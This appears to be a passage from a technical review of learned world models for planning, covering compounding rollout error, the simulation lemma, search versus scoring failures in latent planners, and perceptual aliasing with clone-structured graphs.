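De Tinguy and colleagues object to long plans in flat models because predictions go wrong and the possible action sequences become too numerous to search. Both problems get worse as the goal gets further away. Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured their combined effect in LeWorldModel, a small JEPA with a flat latent space and a planner that searches over single actions. The task was PushT, in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a given position. The planner succeeded in 94.0% of episodes when the goal was 25 steps away, 52.7% at 50 steps and 18.0% at 75. We can't tell from success rates alone whether the model mispredicted the later steps or the planner never tried a good sequence.

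### How small errors grow

Suppose a world model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and a rollout never recovers from a wrong step. After 15 steps, 86% of imagined rollouts are still correct (0.99¹⁵), and after 100 steps, 37% are. With 95% accuracy per step, the figures are 46% and 0.6%.

A latent state is a vector, so a prediction is usually off by some distance rather than simply right or wrong. The model takes each predicted state as the input for the next step, and this can make the error grow or shrink. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) gives the standard derivation. Let ε be the largest error the model can make in one step from a correct state. Let L be the largest factor by which one step of the model can multiply the distance between two latent states (its Lipschitz constant). The error e after each step is then at most L times the old error, plus a new error of ε:

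eₖ₊₁ ≤ L eₖ + ε

The rollout starts with no error, so after K steps the error is at most ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴷ⁻¹).

| L | Largest error after 15 steps | Largest error after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.9ε | 10ε |
| 1.0 | 15ε | 100ε |
| 1.1 | 32ε | about 138,000ε |

The effect of a small error in a robot's imagined position depends on where the robot is in a building. If it keeps driving toward a wall, it ends up touching the wall whether it started 5 or 10 centimetres away, so the error disappears. At a doorway, the same 5-centimetre error may determine whether the robot gets through or hits the frame. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists such sharp changes, along with partial observability and branching futures, as reasons long rollouts are brittle.

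### What the simulation lemma guarantees

Errors in predicted states do harm only if they lead to wrong values. The simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh, limits how wrong the values can be. It compares the value V of a policy in the real environment with the value V̂ of the same policy in the model. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it as

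|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

Here ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward of a step, and ε_T is the largest error in the probabilities of the next state, summed over all next states. If the model gives 1% of the probability to the wrong states, ε_T is 0.02, because the sum counts that 1% both where it is missing and where it was added. The effect of reward errors grows in proportion to the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). The effect of transition errors grows with the square of the horizon, because the chance that the model has predicted a wrong state increases with every step, and each wrong state affects all the rewards that follow.

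The lemma assumes that the model and the environment have the same states and actions, that both are Markov, and that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The two error limits must also hold in every state and for every policy.

For long horizons, the original bound can exceed the highest value that any policy could have. Lobel and Parr trace this to double counting. The usual proof lets another 1% of the probability go astray at every step, even after all of it has already done so. They instead track how much the real and imagined distributions over states still overlap. After t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ, which for a 1% error is the 0.99ᵗ of the example above. This leads to a tighter bound:

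|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

The table applies both bounds to a model with perfect reward predictions and a 1% transition error. The 2019 Dreamer and DreamerV3 use the lower two values of γ as their discount factors.

| γ | Highest possible value | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.997 | 333 | 1,108 | 256 |

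Even the better bound allows an error of 77% at DreamerV3's discount factor. Lobel and Parr prove that no bound based on the same quantities can be lower, with an example where the error is that large. In their example, the agent is in a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but in the model it has a 1% chance per step of moving to a state that gives no reward forever.

Most errors are less harmful than that. A model may get the wallpaper wrong, or place the robot one tile too far back and correct its position later. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) derives a related bound for deterministic environments, using distances between states instead of probabilities, and checks it in 525 artificial test cases. The bound held in all of them. In the median case it was about 65 times the actual error, but in the worst cases it was almost exact.

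The bound also requires γL(1 + L_π) to be below 1, where L_π measures how sharply the policy's actions change with the state. This is a demanding condition, since with γ at 0.997, L(1 + L_π) has to stay below about 1.003. If a robot turns left at one junction and right at another with nearly the same latent state, L_π is large, so the theorem probably doesn't cover its policy.

In practice, errors can also be larger than the formula suggests, because nobody can measure the largest error over all states. Developers measure the average error on recorded data, and the policy may then reach states that the data doesn't cover. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the lemma for this case, with an extra term for the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data. That difference is hard to avoid, since training is meant to find a better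 policy. If h and z no longer encode the location of the white tile, the imagined world doesn't have the same states as the real one, and the lemma doesn't apply.

### Why one-step training leaves long rollouts untrained

In DreamerV3's loss, each prediction starts from a corrected state and reaches only one step ahead. The loss doesn't directly penalize an error at the tenth step of an imagined rollout, when the model has been running on its own predictions.

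If the predicted distributions were perfect, a sampled ẑ would be just as plausible as a corrected z, and long rollouts would be as good as short ones. With imperfect predictions, the network can drift into combinations of h and z that did not occur in training, where ε may be much larger than one would expect from the training loss.

Prediction errors also depend on the actions used in the rollout. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) tested models with and without layer normalization, which rescales a network's internal activity to a standard size. Without it, errors exploded in 16 of 18 setups. Models trained on random actions stayed stable when the rollouts also used random actions, but their errors exploded when the actions came from a better policy, so a test on the training distribution would have missed the problem.

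### How planners and policies exploit a model

A planner that chooses the sequence with the highest predicted return tends to choose one whose return the model overestimates, even if the model underestimates returns just as often. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate the size of this effect in *Search or Scoring?*. If N candidate sequences are equally good and their scores have independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ, the highest score is too high by about σ√(2 ln N). This overestimate grows with N, and is about 4.3σ for the 9,000 candidates that their planner evaluates.

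Training a policy inside the model has the same weakness, because it reinforces actions whose value the model overestimates. Ha and Schmidhuber found this when they trained an agent in a learned simulation of Doom. Dreamer partly corrects the problem by regularly collecting new experience to train the model on.

Lower prediction error doesn't guarantee better planning. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, trained an RSSM on 872 human-piloted landings in the simulated game LunarLander and used it to plan 25 steps ahead. In one training run, the planner's average return peaked at +153 and then collapsed, while the model's validation loss and multi-step prediction error kept improving. Other runs that differed only in random seed did not collapse. Smolyanskiy and Shock screened 108 statistics computable without playing the game,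 and none reliably predicted the collapse.

A policy trained in Dreamer's way, with 15 imagined steps, on a model from before the collapse scored +189.5. This was about the same as a model-free agent that had used 65 times as much real experience. That is a good result for short imagination, but without a comparison on the collapsed model, it doesn't show whether a trained policy is more robust than a planner.

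*Dream-MPC* (2026) improves short plans by following gradients through a world model. On the acrobot swing-up task, it reports only small differences between predicted and actual returns, across three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests that a short horizon and replanning at every step limited how much the planner exploited the model's errors.

### What survives fifteen imagined steps

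In *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly an RSSM loses information about whether there is an obstacle on the road. Their model drove a car in the CARLA simulator. It had 256 numbers in h and 64 in z, and it learned from 96,000 frames of expert driving. They trained a small network, called a probe, to detect obstacles from the corrected latent state, then applied the same probe to imagined states.

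The test used 100 sequences with an obstacle and 100 without. The AUC in the table is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen sequence with an obstacle higher than a randomly chosen one without, so 0.5 is chance. The separation is the difference between the probe's average scores for the two groups.

| Latent state | AUC | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 0.851 | 4.89 |
| After 1 imagined step | 0.788 | 3.59 |
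| After 5 | 0.768 | 3.01 |
| After 10 | 0.742 | 2.54 |
| After 15 | 0.707 | 2.11 |

The AUC falls by 0.144 in total, and the largest drop, 0.063, comes at the first step. Compounding error alone would not produce this pattern. Part of the first drop may come from the probe, which was trained only on corrected states and may be less accurate on imagined ones. Kwon and colleagues argue that such a mismatch would cause only a single drop at the first step, but it could also cause later declines if imagined states look less and less like corrected ones as the rollout continues. The study also had no labels for what should lie ahead of the car at each imagined step, so the model may sometimes have been right to stop predicting an obstacle. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that a probe trained on imagined states would help. More than one training run would also help.

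The car avoided all 28 obstacles when the planner received their coordinates, but none when it had to rely on its latent state. The 15 steps alone don't explain this difference, because without the coordinates the planner also lost several hand-built aids, including a penalty for obstacles and a steering reflex. Its learned preferences came from obstacle-free driving and initially rated states with an obstacle as more desirable.

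The usual safeguard, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is to train several models and treat disagreement among them as a warning that they are extrapolating. Kwon and colleagues' planner had five prediction heads for this purpose. The more worrying result is that disagreement among the heads separated roads with obstacles from clear ones with an AUC of only 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after 15, which is close to guessing, because the heads had all lost the obstacle in the same way.

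Hafner and colleagues report a much more favourable result in the 2019 Dreamer paper. They gave a trained RSSM the first five images of two held-out recordings, then only the actions for the next 45 steps. They describe the decoded predictions as accurate for all 45 steps, three times the length of Dreamer's imagined rollouts.

These findings are compatible. Hafner and colleagues show two examples and judge them by how the images look, but an image can look right even when a small, important object is missing. The actions also came from recordings, so no policy was choosing actions that led the model into errors. Kwon and colleagues used a small model and leave open whether DreamerV3 has the same gap. Neither study measures how well a model remembers the layout of a building, which requires an environment, such as a maze, where the true layout is available for comparison.

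### Training on longer rollouts and imagining shorter ones

One remedy is to train the model the way the agent will use it. The model predicts several steps in a row from its own outputs, and the loss compares each prediction with what happened. *Predictive but Not Plannable* proposes doing this for several horizons at once.

Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested how much training on multi-step rollouts helps on simulated robot-arm tasks. Their models predict the features that a frozen, pretrained vision network extracts from images. At points along an expert's demonstration, the model ranked the expert's next five steps against 100 random alternatives by how close it predicted each would come to a later image from the demonstration. A model trained on single steps ranked the expert's steps in the top tenth for targets up to five steps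 away. Training on five-step rollouts extended this range to ten steps, but neither training on 20-step rollouts nor using a predictor 81 times larger extended it further.

But the ten-step limit had little to do with accuracy. The planner imagined only five steps ahead, however far away the target was. When Alrasheed and colleagues let it imagine all the way to the target, the model trained on five-step rollouts still ranked the expert reliably at 30 steps. Errors accumulated over those 30 steps, but not enough to spoil the ranking.

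Dreamer's own remedy is to keep rollouts short and let the value function account for everything beyond them. This keeps the imagined states realistic, but it doesn't remove the model's errors from the values. Suppose the robot stands at a locked door with a reward of 1 behind it, and the model gives it a 1% chance of getting through at each attempt. The true value of standing there and pushing is 0. With γ at 0.997, the value in the model is

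V = 0.997 × (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × V), so V ≈ 0.77

A 15-step rollout gets through the door only 14% of the time. The other 86% of rollouts end in front of the door, where the value function adds its current estimate. Repeated training raises that estimate until it settles at 0.77, and it would settle at the same number with one-step or 1,000-step rollouts. The effective horizon in the simulation lemma depends on γ, so shortening the imagination horizon doesn't change it. Real data corrects the value, either through new recordings that improve the model or through the loss that DreamerV3 applies to recorded rewards.

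Cutting rollouts short can itself inflate value estimates. Smolyanskiy and Shock cite work by Sims and colleagues showing that this can happen with an exact model of the dynamics. Some states appear in rollouts only at the last step. The agent uses the values of these states but never trains them, so nothing corrects an overestimate. The risk is greatest for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings, because Dreamer's usual loop eventually visits many of these states.

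### A billion sequences

Planning further ahead can be hard even with perfect predictions, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. With four possible actions at each step, there are 4¹⁵, or about 1.07 billion, sequences of 15 steps and about 10²⁴ sequences of 40. A planner that evaluates 9,000 sequences per decision would try about one in 120,000 of the possible 15-step sequences.

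Random sampling is often enough, because many sequences lead to nearly the same place and the cross-entropy method narrows the search with each round. But the method needs some early samples to score higher than others because they are closer to a good plan. If the robot earns a reward only after ten particular moves in a row, a random sequence will begin with those moves about once in a million tries. A first round of 300 samples will almost certainly contain no such sequence, and if all 300 score zero, there is no basis for choosing which ones should guide the next round.

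Gradient planners start with one action sequence, calculate how a small change in each action would alter the predicted outcome, and adjust all the actions together. This scales better with the length of the plan than guessing sequences does, but it depends on the score having a useful slope. When the only reward is far away, the score is flat. When a wall is in the way, a plan that ends right up against it can be a local optimum, because every small change moves the end of the plan away from the goal. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes both problems and a third. Gradient descent can lead the model into states that weren't in its training data, where errors compound. The paper's remedy is to keep adding new trajectories to the training data and retraining the model on them.

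### When the shortest distance leads into a wall

Many planners in recent studies receive an image of the goal instead of a reward to maximize. They encode the image and look for actions whose predicted final state is closest to it in latent space. This makes it easy to set new goals, but it assumes that a smaller latent distance means progress toward the goal.

TwoRoom is a simple test of that assumption. A wall with a doorway separates two rooms, and the agent has to reach a goal in the other room. The spot just across the wall from the goal is close to it in a straight line, but the agent may have to move away from the goal to get to the door. A planner that can't look far enough ahead to get through the doorway will keep the agent at the wall.

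*World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports another problem. LeWorldModel succeeded in only 1.7% of the paper's TwoRoom trials and typically stopped near the wall. A linear formula could recover the agent's position from the latent state to within about 1.8 pixels, but the latent directions that encode position made up only 0.5–0.7% of the squared distance to the goal. The rest came from variation that had little to do with position.

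When Li and colleagues kept the same model and planner but measured distance only along those directions, success rose to 90.8%. A larger search with the original distance, using 1,000 samples per round, reached only 2.5%. The new distance is still a straight line that ignores the wall, so in this test the wall caused fewer failures than the original distance, which barely depended on position. This is presumably because the plans were long enough to get through the door once doing so improved the score.

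Their own solution replaces distance with time. A small network is trained to predict how many steps separate two latent states from the same recorded trajectory. Using this estimate as the score raised success from 7.0% to 96.7% on the main set of trials. With shuffled time labels, success fell to zero. The network also needed training pairs that were far apart in time. In one comparison, success was 35.0% when it trained only on pairs up to 50 steps apart, against 97.5% with pairs from whole episodes.

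Alrasheed and colleagues show that planning can fail even with a perfect model if the distance used to score plans is misleading. They replaced their learned model with the simulator and scored each plan by the true distance of the robot's hand and the objects from the target. With five-step plans, success fell from 92% for targets five steps away to 41% for targets 20 steps away. Success with the learned model was 40% at 20 steps, so better predictions would have gained almost nothing. The distance can mislead because, in many of these tasks, the hand must first move into position for a grasp, which can take it further from the target.

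### Telling a bad search from a bad model

Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, also replaced a learned model with the true dynamics, this time to test the search. They used LeWorldModel's planner, with 30 rounds of 300 samples. In Two-Room, their version of the wall test, the success rate was 87.7% with the learned model and 85.5% with the true dynamics, a difference that could be due to chance. In a task where a robot pushes a cube to a target, the true dynamics raised the success rate from 66.2% to 76.8%.

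Gao and colleagues then looked at the failures that remained with perfect predictions. In 86 of 87 failed Two-Room episodes and 127 of 139 failed cube episodes, none of the candidates at either of the two planning stages would have reached the goal. When any candidate would have succeeded, the planner nearly always ranked a successful one first.

Their agent, IMWM (for "intuition model + world model"), starts the search from the actions in a similar recorded demonstration. It also has a network, trained on demonstrations, that estimates how well a sequence of actions suits a given start and goal. Together, these additions raised success to 99.2% in Two-Room and 94.7% in the cube task without changing the learned world model. Starting from a demonstration alone raised success to 98.2% and 88.3%. In Reacher, a task in which an arm moves its tip to a target, starting from a demonstration lowered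 success from 83.2% to 64.8%, so IMWM checks in advance whether the demonstrations look useful and plans without them if not.

The experiment is strong evidence that prediction error was not the main problem in these two tasks. It is weaker evidence that the search was at fault rather than the latent distance guiding it. Each round of the cross-entropy method samples around the best-scoring sequences from the previous round, so a misleading distance also determines which sequences the planner tries. In Li and colleagues' version of the task, the best of 300 candidate sequences made 38 pixels of progress when latent distance had guided the search, and 128 when their time estimate had. A planner can therefore lack good candidates because its score was bad in earlier rounds.

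Jia and colleagues check whether each planning failure came from the search or from the model and distance measure used to score plans. They take an action sequence known to reach the goal and score it with the planner's own model. If it scores better than everything the planner tried, the search missed it, and if it scores worse, the model or the distance measure was wrong. On standard PushT episodes, the search had missed the solution in 29 of 34 failures with one world model and 23 of 28 with another.

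On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the known solution never scored better than the planner's choice. The distance separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.94 when applied to the images that the simulator actually produced, but only 0.54 when applied to the model's predictions of those images, so the distance was not the cause of the failures there. A search four times as large improved real outcomes only where search had been the problem.

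The cause of failure can also change with distance. When Jia and colleagues doubled the distance to the goal in PushT, half of one model's failures became scoring failures. The falling success rates that Caselli and colleagues measured in the same task may therefore have different causes at 25 and 75 steps.

Replanning can hide many of these weaknesses. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, studied a planner that solved 91% of episodes in PointMaze, a simple maze task. At the end of a search, its top-scored candidate was no more likely to succeed than a randomly chosen one. The planner still succeeded because it searched widely and could replan after each new observation.

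Replanning can also fail when a plan is scored at a step the agent won't carry out. A planner may optimize 25 steps, carry out only the first five and then plan again. If the score depends only on the 25th step, a plan that wanders for 20 steps before heading to the goal scores as well as one that heads there immediately, so the agent may only ever wander. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang found this mismatch in planners like LeWorldModel's. Scoring the plan at the last step the agent would carry out fixed the problem on PushT and the ordinary TwoRoom task.

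It did not fix a harder version of TwoRoom with a distant door, where the best latent score reached only 26.5% success, even though some of the scores tested used a learned value function. Giving the planner intermediate waypoints and a separate local controller raised success to between 78.8% and 92.7%. This supports de Tinguy and colleagues better than the flat planner's falling success rates do, because it suggests that subgoals can help where a better score does not. But looking up the nearest recorded example also performed well, so the waypoints may have helped mainly by bringing in routes from the data. Higher-level planning can also exploit errors in the model. Caselli and colleagues' search for subgoals favoured ones that scored well under the model but were poor targets for the agent.

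### What takes the place of search in Dreamer

Dreamer uses a value function instead of comparing a billion action sequences or measuring distances to a goal image. A detour through a doorway therefore scores well if it has led to reward before. Errors still compound, both within the 15 imagined steps and through the value estimates, as in the locked door example.

Some evidence suggests that a learned value function can replace most of a planner's search. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) gave several different planners a learned value function in TwoRoom. When the planners used latent distance as the score, they had no usable measure of progress. With the value function and a horizon of 25 steps, most of them succeeded almost every time, although their search methods and amounts of computation differed greatly. They needed no higher level or separate map. This result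 may not generalize, since the planner still failed with Vesessook and Yang's distant door even when it had a learned value function.

For Dreamer, the hard part is learning the values. The planners in these studies start with an image of the goal and often with recordings of successful journeys. A robot looking for the white tile has neither, and it has to reach the tile once before its value function can learn anything. The number of possible sequences matters here because a robot acting at random has to try them one at a time in the real world. If reaching the tile takes ten particular moves, and the robot has only three actions to choose from at each step, a random attempt has a one in 59,049 chance of success.

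Better exploration can help even if the latent space stays the same. *Enter the Void* (Sundar, Luo and Wang, 2025) adds a planner to Dreamer that looks for imagined futures in which the model is uncertain about the next latent state. Acting on these plans produces informative data even when there is no reward. A second, small policy decides how to weigh uncertainty against reward and when to replace a plan. In randomly generated three-dimensional mazes, this agent finished 50% faster than ordinary Dreamer, and its policy needed 60% as many environment steps to converge.

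The experiment suggests that at least part of Dreamer's difficulty in mazes comes from the experience it collects. The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of exploration, because the added planner also helps choose actions and makes decisions on two time scales. Sundar and colleagues note that their method needs a model that can predict many steps ahead with little error, so compounding error limits exploration too.

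Once the robot has found the tile, its value function still has to estimate how far away each place is. This is comparatively easy in TwoRoom, because a single image reveals the agent's position almost exactly. It is harder for the robot, because its camera shows only the room it is in, and another room may look the same.

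## Different places that look the same

A robot with an accurate map and a good planner can still take the wrong door if it mistakes one room for another. According to de Tinguy and colleagues, single-level models often make this mistake because they lack the abstraction to distinguish places that look identical.

### What perceptual aliasing is

Perceptual aliasing means that two different states produce the same observation. Lonnie Chrisman was already using the term in reinforcement learning in 1992. Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, a benchmark of Atari games with added uncertainty, write it as

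O(o | sᵢ) = O(o | sⱼ) = 1, where sᵢ ≠ sⱼ

Here O(o | s) is the probability of observing o in state s. Aliasing is harmful only when the two states require different actions. If two corners look identical and the robot should turn left at both, it can treat them as one corner and learn faster.

Noise is the reverse problem, in which one state produces several observations. A flickering lamp makes one room look different from moment to moment, and the robot can average several images to compensate. But no number of images taken from the same spot will distinguish two identical rooms. The distinction between the two problems depends partly on what counts as the state. *NashDreamer* (2026), which adapts DreamerV3 to games with hidden information, notes that adding a hidden variable to the state (in this example, whether the lamp is on) turns a noisy observation into a deterministic one.

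A hidden object also fits the formal definition, because the image is the same wherever the object is. But the robot may know exactly where it is and only need to look behind a box. If two rooms are identical, looking harder doesn't help, so the robot has to remember how it got there or go somewhere more distinctive. Barsainyan and colleagues tested DreamerV3 on hidden objects by covering parts of the screen in 75% of frames in the game BankHeist, then comparing predictions that started from clear and obscured images. The error was 1.15 higher from obscured images, but the spread was ±2.46, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

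Partial observability covers all of these cases and others, such as a cart whose speed doesn't show in a single image.

### Two rooms, two doors

Suppose the building has two identical purple rooms, one in the east and one in the west, and the white tile is in a third room between them. The robot enters either purple room from the south. The left door of the east room and the right door of the west room lead to the tile. The other door in each room leads outside and ends the episode with no reward.

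A red mat lies outside the east room. The camera picks it up on 90% of trips into that room, and on 10% of trips into the west room it picks up a shadow that looks just like the mat. Before the clue, each room has a probability of 0.5. If the camera shows a mat, the belief becomes

b(east) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

Inside the room, every image is equally likely in both places, so the belief stays at 0.9 as long as the robot remembers it. The robot should go left if it saw a mat and right if it didn't, and it will reach the tile 90% of the time.

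Suppose a model has merged the two rooms into one latent state and lost the information about the mat. It still predicts the purple walls perfectly, but it predicts a 50% chance of finding the tile behind either door, so neither door is a better choice and the policy succeeds half the time. If 70% of the recorded visits were to the east room, the model predicts a 70% chance of finding the tile behind the left door. The best policy is then to go left every time, which always works in the east room and never in the west. An average success rate of 70% would hide that failure.

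Merging can also lead the model to predict routes that don't exist. For example, it may predict that the robot can enter the west room from the corridor, turn round and come out in the corridor outside the east room.

Barsainyan and colleagues give a formula that separates this kind of uncertainty from ordinary randomness:

Var[s′ | o, a] = E[ Var[s′ | s, a] ] + Var[ E[s′ | s, a] ]

E[Var] is the variance that would remain if the agent knew its true state, and Var[E] is the variance that comes from not knowing it. The same formula works for rewards. Suppose the doors jam one time in ten, which also ends the episode. If the robot has no idea which room it is in, the reward for going left has a variance of 0.2475. Of this, 0.045 comes from the jamming and 0.2025 from the aliasing. Remembering the mat cuts the aliasing part to about 0.073. Knowing the room for certain would remove it, leaving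 only the variance from jamming.

### Why a recurrent state can separate the rooms

A model can represent two situations with different latent states even when their images are identical. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses the term "state aliasing" for cases where the internal state also fails to distinguish them. This can happen because the observations are insufficient, or because the model has compressed away a critical feature or has not integrated the history correctly. De Tinguy and colleagues' criticism holds only if there is state aliasing, not just perceptual aliasing, where the images match.

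Dreamer's h can retain the clue after the robot enters the room. One of its numbers could rise when the robot sees the mat and stay high until the robot leaves the room. The encoder uses h as well as the image, so z can also differ between the two rooms. This design allows Dreamer to represent the rooms differently, but it has to learn to do so during training.

### Why training may merge them

Merging two places that look the same does not hurt the model's predictions while the robot stays in the room, because the next image is the same either way. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports similar merging in models trained to predict the next move in a board game. These models tend to group different positions that allow the same legal moves, and they often recover only enough of the board to work out those moves.

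Training pushes Dreamer more strongly to distinguish the rooms, because the model passes h from step to step. If it predicts the wrong view when the robot opens a door, training can trace the error back to when the mat was visible. This works only if the mat and the door are in the same training sequence. Suppose they are 40 steps apart and DreamerV3 cuts its 64-step sequences at random points. Only 24 in 64 of the sequences that include the door, or 37.5%, also include the mat, and none do if the two are 64 or more steps apart.

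Resetting the state makes this worse. If a training sequence starts inside the purple room with a blank h, the model has no information about the mat, so its best possible prediction is 50% for each door, and training teaches it to predict that. DreamerV3 avoids the blank start by storing latent states, but a stored state helps here only if the model had already learned to keep the clue. Training the policy on its mistakes doesn't correct h either, because the world model stays fixed while the policy learns.

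The floor of 1 nat in DreamerV3's KL loss might also contribute, because finding out which of two equally likely things is behind the door provides only 0.69 nats of information. This comparison is this report's own calculation and doesn't show that the floor causes the failure.

The gap is narrow, because an outcome with predicted probability p adds −ln p nats to the KL, which exceeds the 1-nat floor once p falls below about 0.37. In the 70/30 case, the rarer outcome adds 1.2 nats, so the KL terms train the model to remember the mat. An even choice among three rooms adds 1.1 nats. The reconstruction loss has no floor, so it still trains the encoder to record the tile. Training the same agent with a lower floor would show whether the gap matters in practice.

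### Clone-structured graphs

*Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps* (George, Rikhye and colleagues, 2021) proposes a hidden Markov model that deals with aliasing directly by giving each possible observation several hidden states, or clones. All the clones of "purple room" produce the same observation, but each has its own probabilities for what comes next.

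Suppose an agent has seen only the sequences A, C, E and B, C, D. A model with a single state for C will also consider A, C, D likely. With two clones of C, one can follow A and lead to E, while the other follows B and leads to D. The probability of a whole walk, with observations x and actions a, is a sum over all the ways of assigning clones z to the observations:

P(x, a) = Σ P(z₁) Π P(zₙ₊₁, aₙ | zₙ)

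Nobody tells the model which clone belongs to which place. It learns this by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps:

1. For every moment of the recorded walk, calculate how probable each clone is, given everything that happened before and after.
2. Count the expected transitions between clones and use the counts as the new transition probabilities.

The model can also use later observations to infer where the robot was earlier. If the robot finds the tile behind the left door, the model can infer that the robot was in the east room all along. Dreamer's encoder, by contrast, uses only past and present images, and its training sequences are far shorter than the walks of 10,000 to 50,000 steps that George and colleagues used.

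To plan, the model fixes the current clone and the goal clone, spreads probability forward through the graph until it reaches the goal, and then traces the actions back. Routes that lead to the same clone merge, so the amount of computation depends on the number of clones and steps, not on the number of possible action sequences, which grows exponentially.

In one test, an agent walked at random through a room with 48 locations but only four different observations. The model recovered the layout perfectly and ended up using 48 hidden states. It also learned a 6 by 8 room that looked the same everywhere except near the walls. In a 9 by 11 version, it couldn't tell a few locations in the middle apart.

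A harder test used two overlapping rooms, which the agent explored in separate walks. One room also contained a decoy patch that looked identical to the overlap. The model joined the two rooms at the overlap and kept the decoy separate. While the agent was still inside the overlap, clones for both patches were active, as a belief state requires. One step outside the overlap resolved the ambiguity. In another experiment, a single model learned five rooms made from the same 25 observations in different arrangements, without being told when the agent had changed rooms.

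These results show that a model can tell identical places apart without levels, since this one has a single latent space and one time step. George and colleagues added levels in a maze of 16 rooms with repeated observations. After the model had learned the maze, an algorithm grouped the clones into rooms or parts of rooms, and then into four larger areas, which reduced the computation needed for planning. On a smaller graph, the same kind of grouping failed when it relied on the raw observations, so in these experiments the hierarchy depended on first telling the places apart.

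### A transformer that builds a map

In *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning*, Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues (2024) combine this idea with a transformer. The transformer reads the history of observations and actions, and a bottleneck rounds its output to the nearest of 1,000 learned codes. The model must predict what comes next from this code and the agent's next actions. After training, Dedieu and colleagues count how often each action leads from one code to another, turn the frequent transitions into a graph and run a standard shortest-path algorithm on it.

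Each test room had 15 by 20 locations, four different observations and a 4 by 4 patch that appeared twice. A random walk connected two points in 300 steps, and the models had to find a shorter route between them. For comparison, an ordinary transformer and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, each simulated 100 random walks and searched for one that reached the target. The table gives averages over ten rooms.

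| Model | Next observation correct | Found a shorter valid route | Route length compared with the shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.9% | 32.0% | 16.8 times |
| Ordinary transformer | 99.0% | 29.5% | 16.8 times |
| Bottleneck, trained to predict one step | 98.9% | 6.6% | 1.0 times |
| Bottleneck, trained to predict three steps | 99.1% | 99.6% | 1.0 times |

The two bottleneck models predict the next observation almost equally well, but only the one trained to predict three steps ahead can plan. One-step training gives the same code to places whose neighbours look the same, so the graph contains shortcuts that don't exist in the environment. Three-step training separates these places when their surroundings differ a little further away. Training the model to predict its own next code worked about as well, with a success rate of 99.2%.

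This comparison is clean, but it probably overstates how much Dreamer would merge. The code doesn't need to preserve the difference between two places because the transformer processes the whole history again at the next step. An RSSM can't do this, so if h loses the difference, later predictions in the same training sequence also get worse.

The LSTM is a closer match for h. It must track its position well to predict 98.9% of observations in a room where four colours cover 300 locations. Its poor planning reflects the search more than the memory, because random walks are a very inefficient way to find a route, and the LSTM was also unreliable at detecting when it had arrived. A value function like Dreamer's might have led to much better planning with the same memory.

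Dedieu and colleagues also tested the models in new rooms, which is closer to de Tinguy and colleagues' test of DreamerV3. After training on more than 5,000 smaller rooms, both kinds of transformer predicted observations almost perfectly in rooms they had never visited, while the LSTM was less accurate. The new rooms had the same pattern as the old ones but different colours, so this is still an easier test than a maze with a new layout.

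### From symbols to camera images

The robot couldn't use George and colleagues' original model because that model needs a fixed list of possible observations, and the robot's camera rarely produces the same image twice. Dedieu and colleagues' transformer also accepts only categories, so for a test in three-dimensional rooms they sorted the images into 128 clusters. The model then planned almost perfectly with four parallel bottlenecks, but training failed with only one. Clustering images by appearance could easily discard the one white tile that distinguishes two rooms.

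Memory is another limit, because the amount a clone-structured graph needs can grow with the square of the number of hidden states, as Dedieu and colleagues point out. With 128 observations and 20 clones each, there are 2,560 states and about 6.6 million possible transitions per action. With 10,000 observations and the same number of clones each, there are 200,000 states and 40 billion possible transitions per action. In practice, a model can save memory by skipping pairs of observations that never occur in succession.

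*Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs* (Nikzad, Sarbishegi and colleagues, 2026) replaces expectation-maximisation with gradient descent, so that the graph and an image encoder can learn together. The encoder sorts each image into one of a few categories, and the graph's prediction errors help shape those categories. In the test environments, every location had a digit, and each visit showed a new handwritten example of it. The model recovered the layout of four such environments with few wrong or missing connections.

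This improves on fixed symbols, but it used at most ten categories, and handwritten digits are far simpler than views of a building. Nikzad and colleagues also set the number of clones by hand before training. *Learning dynamic cognitive map with autonomous navigation* instead uses a map that adds places as the agent explores, and compares this approach with clone-structured graphs in aliased mazes of 7 to 23 rooms. Nikzad and colleagues note that this method learns by counting, which makes it hard to train together with an image network.

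### Tests of neural world models

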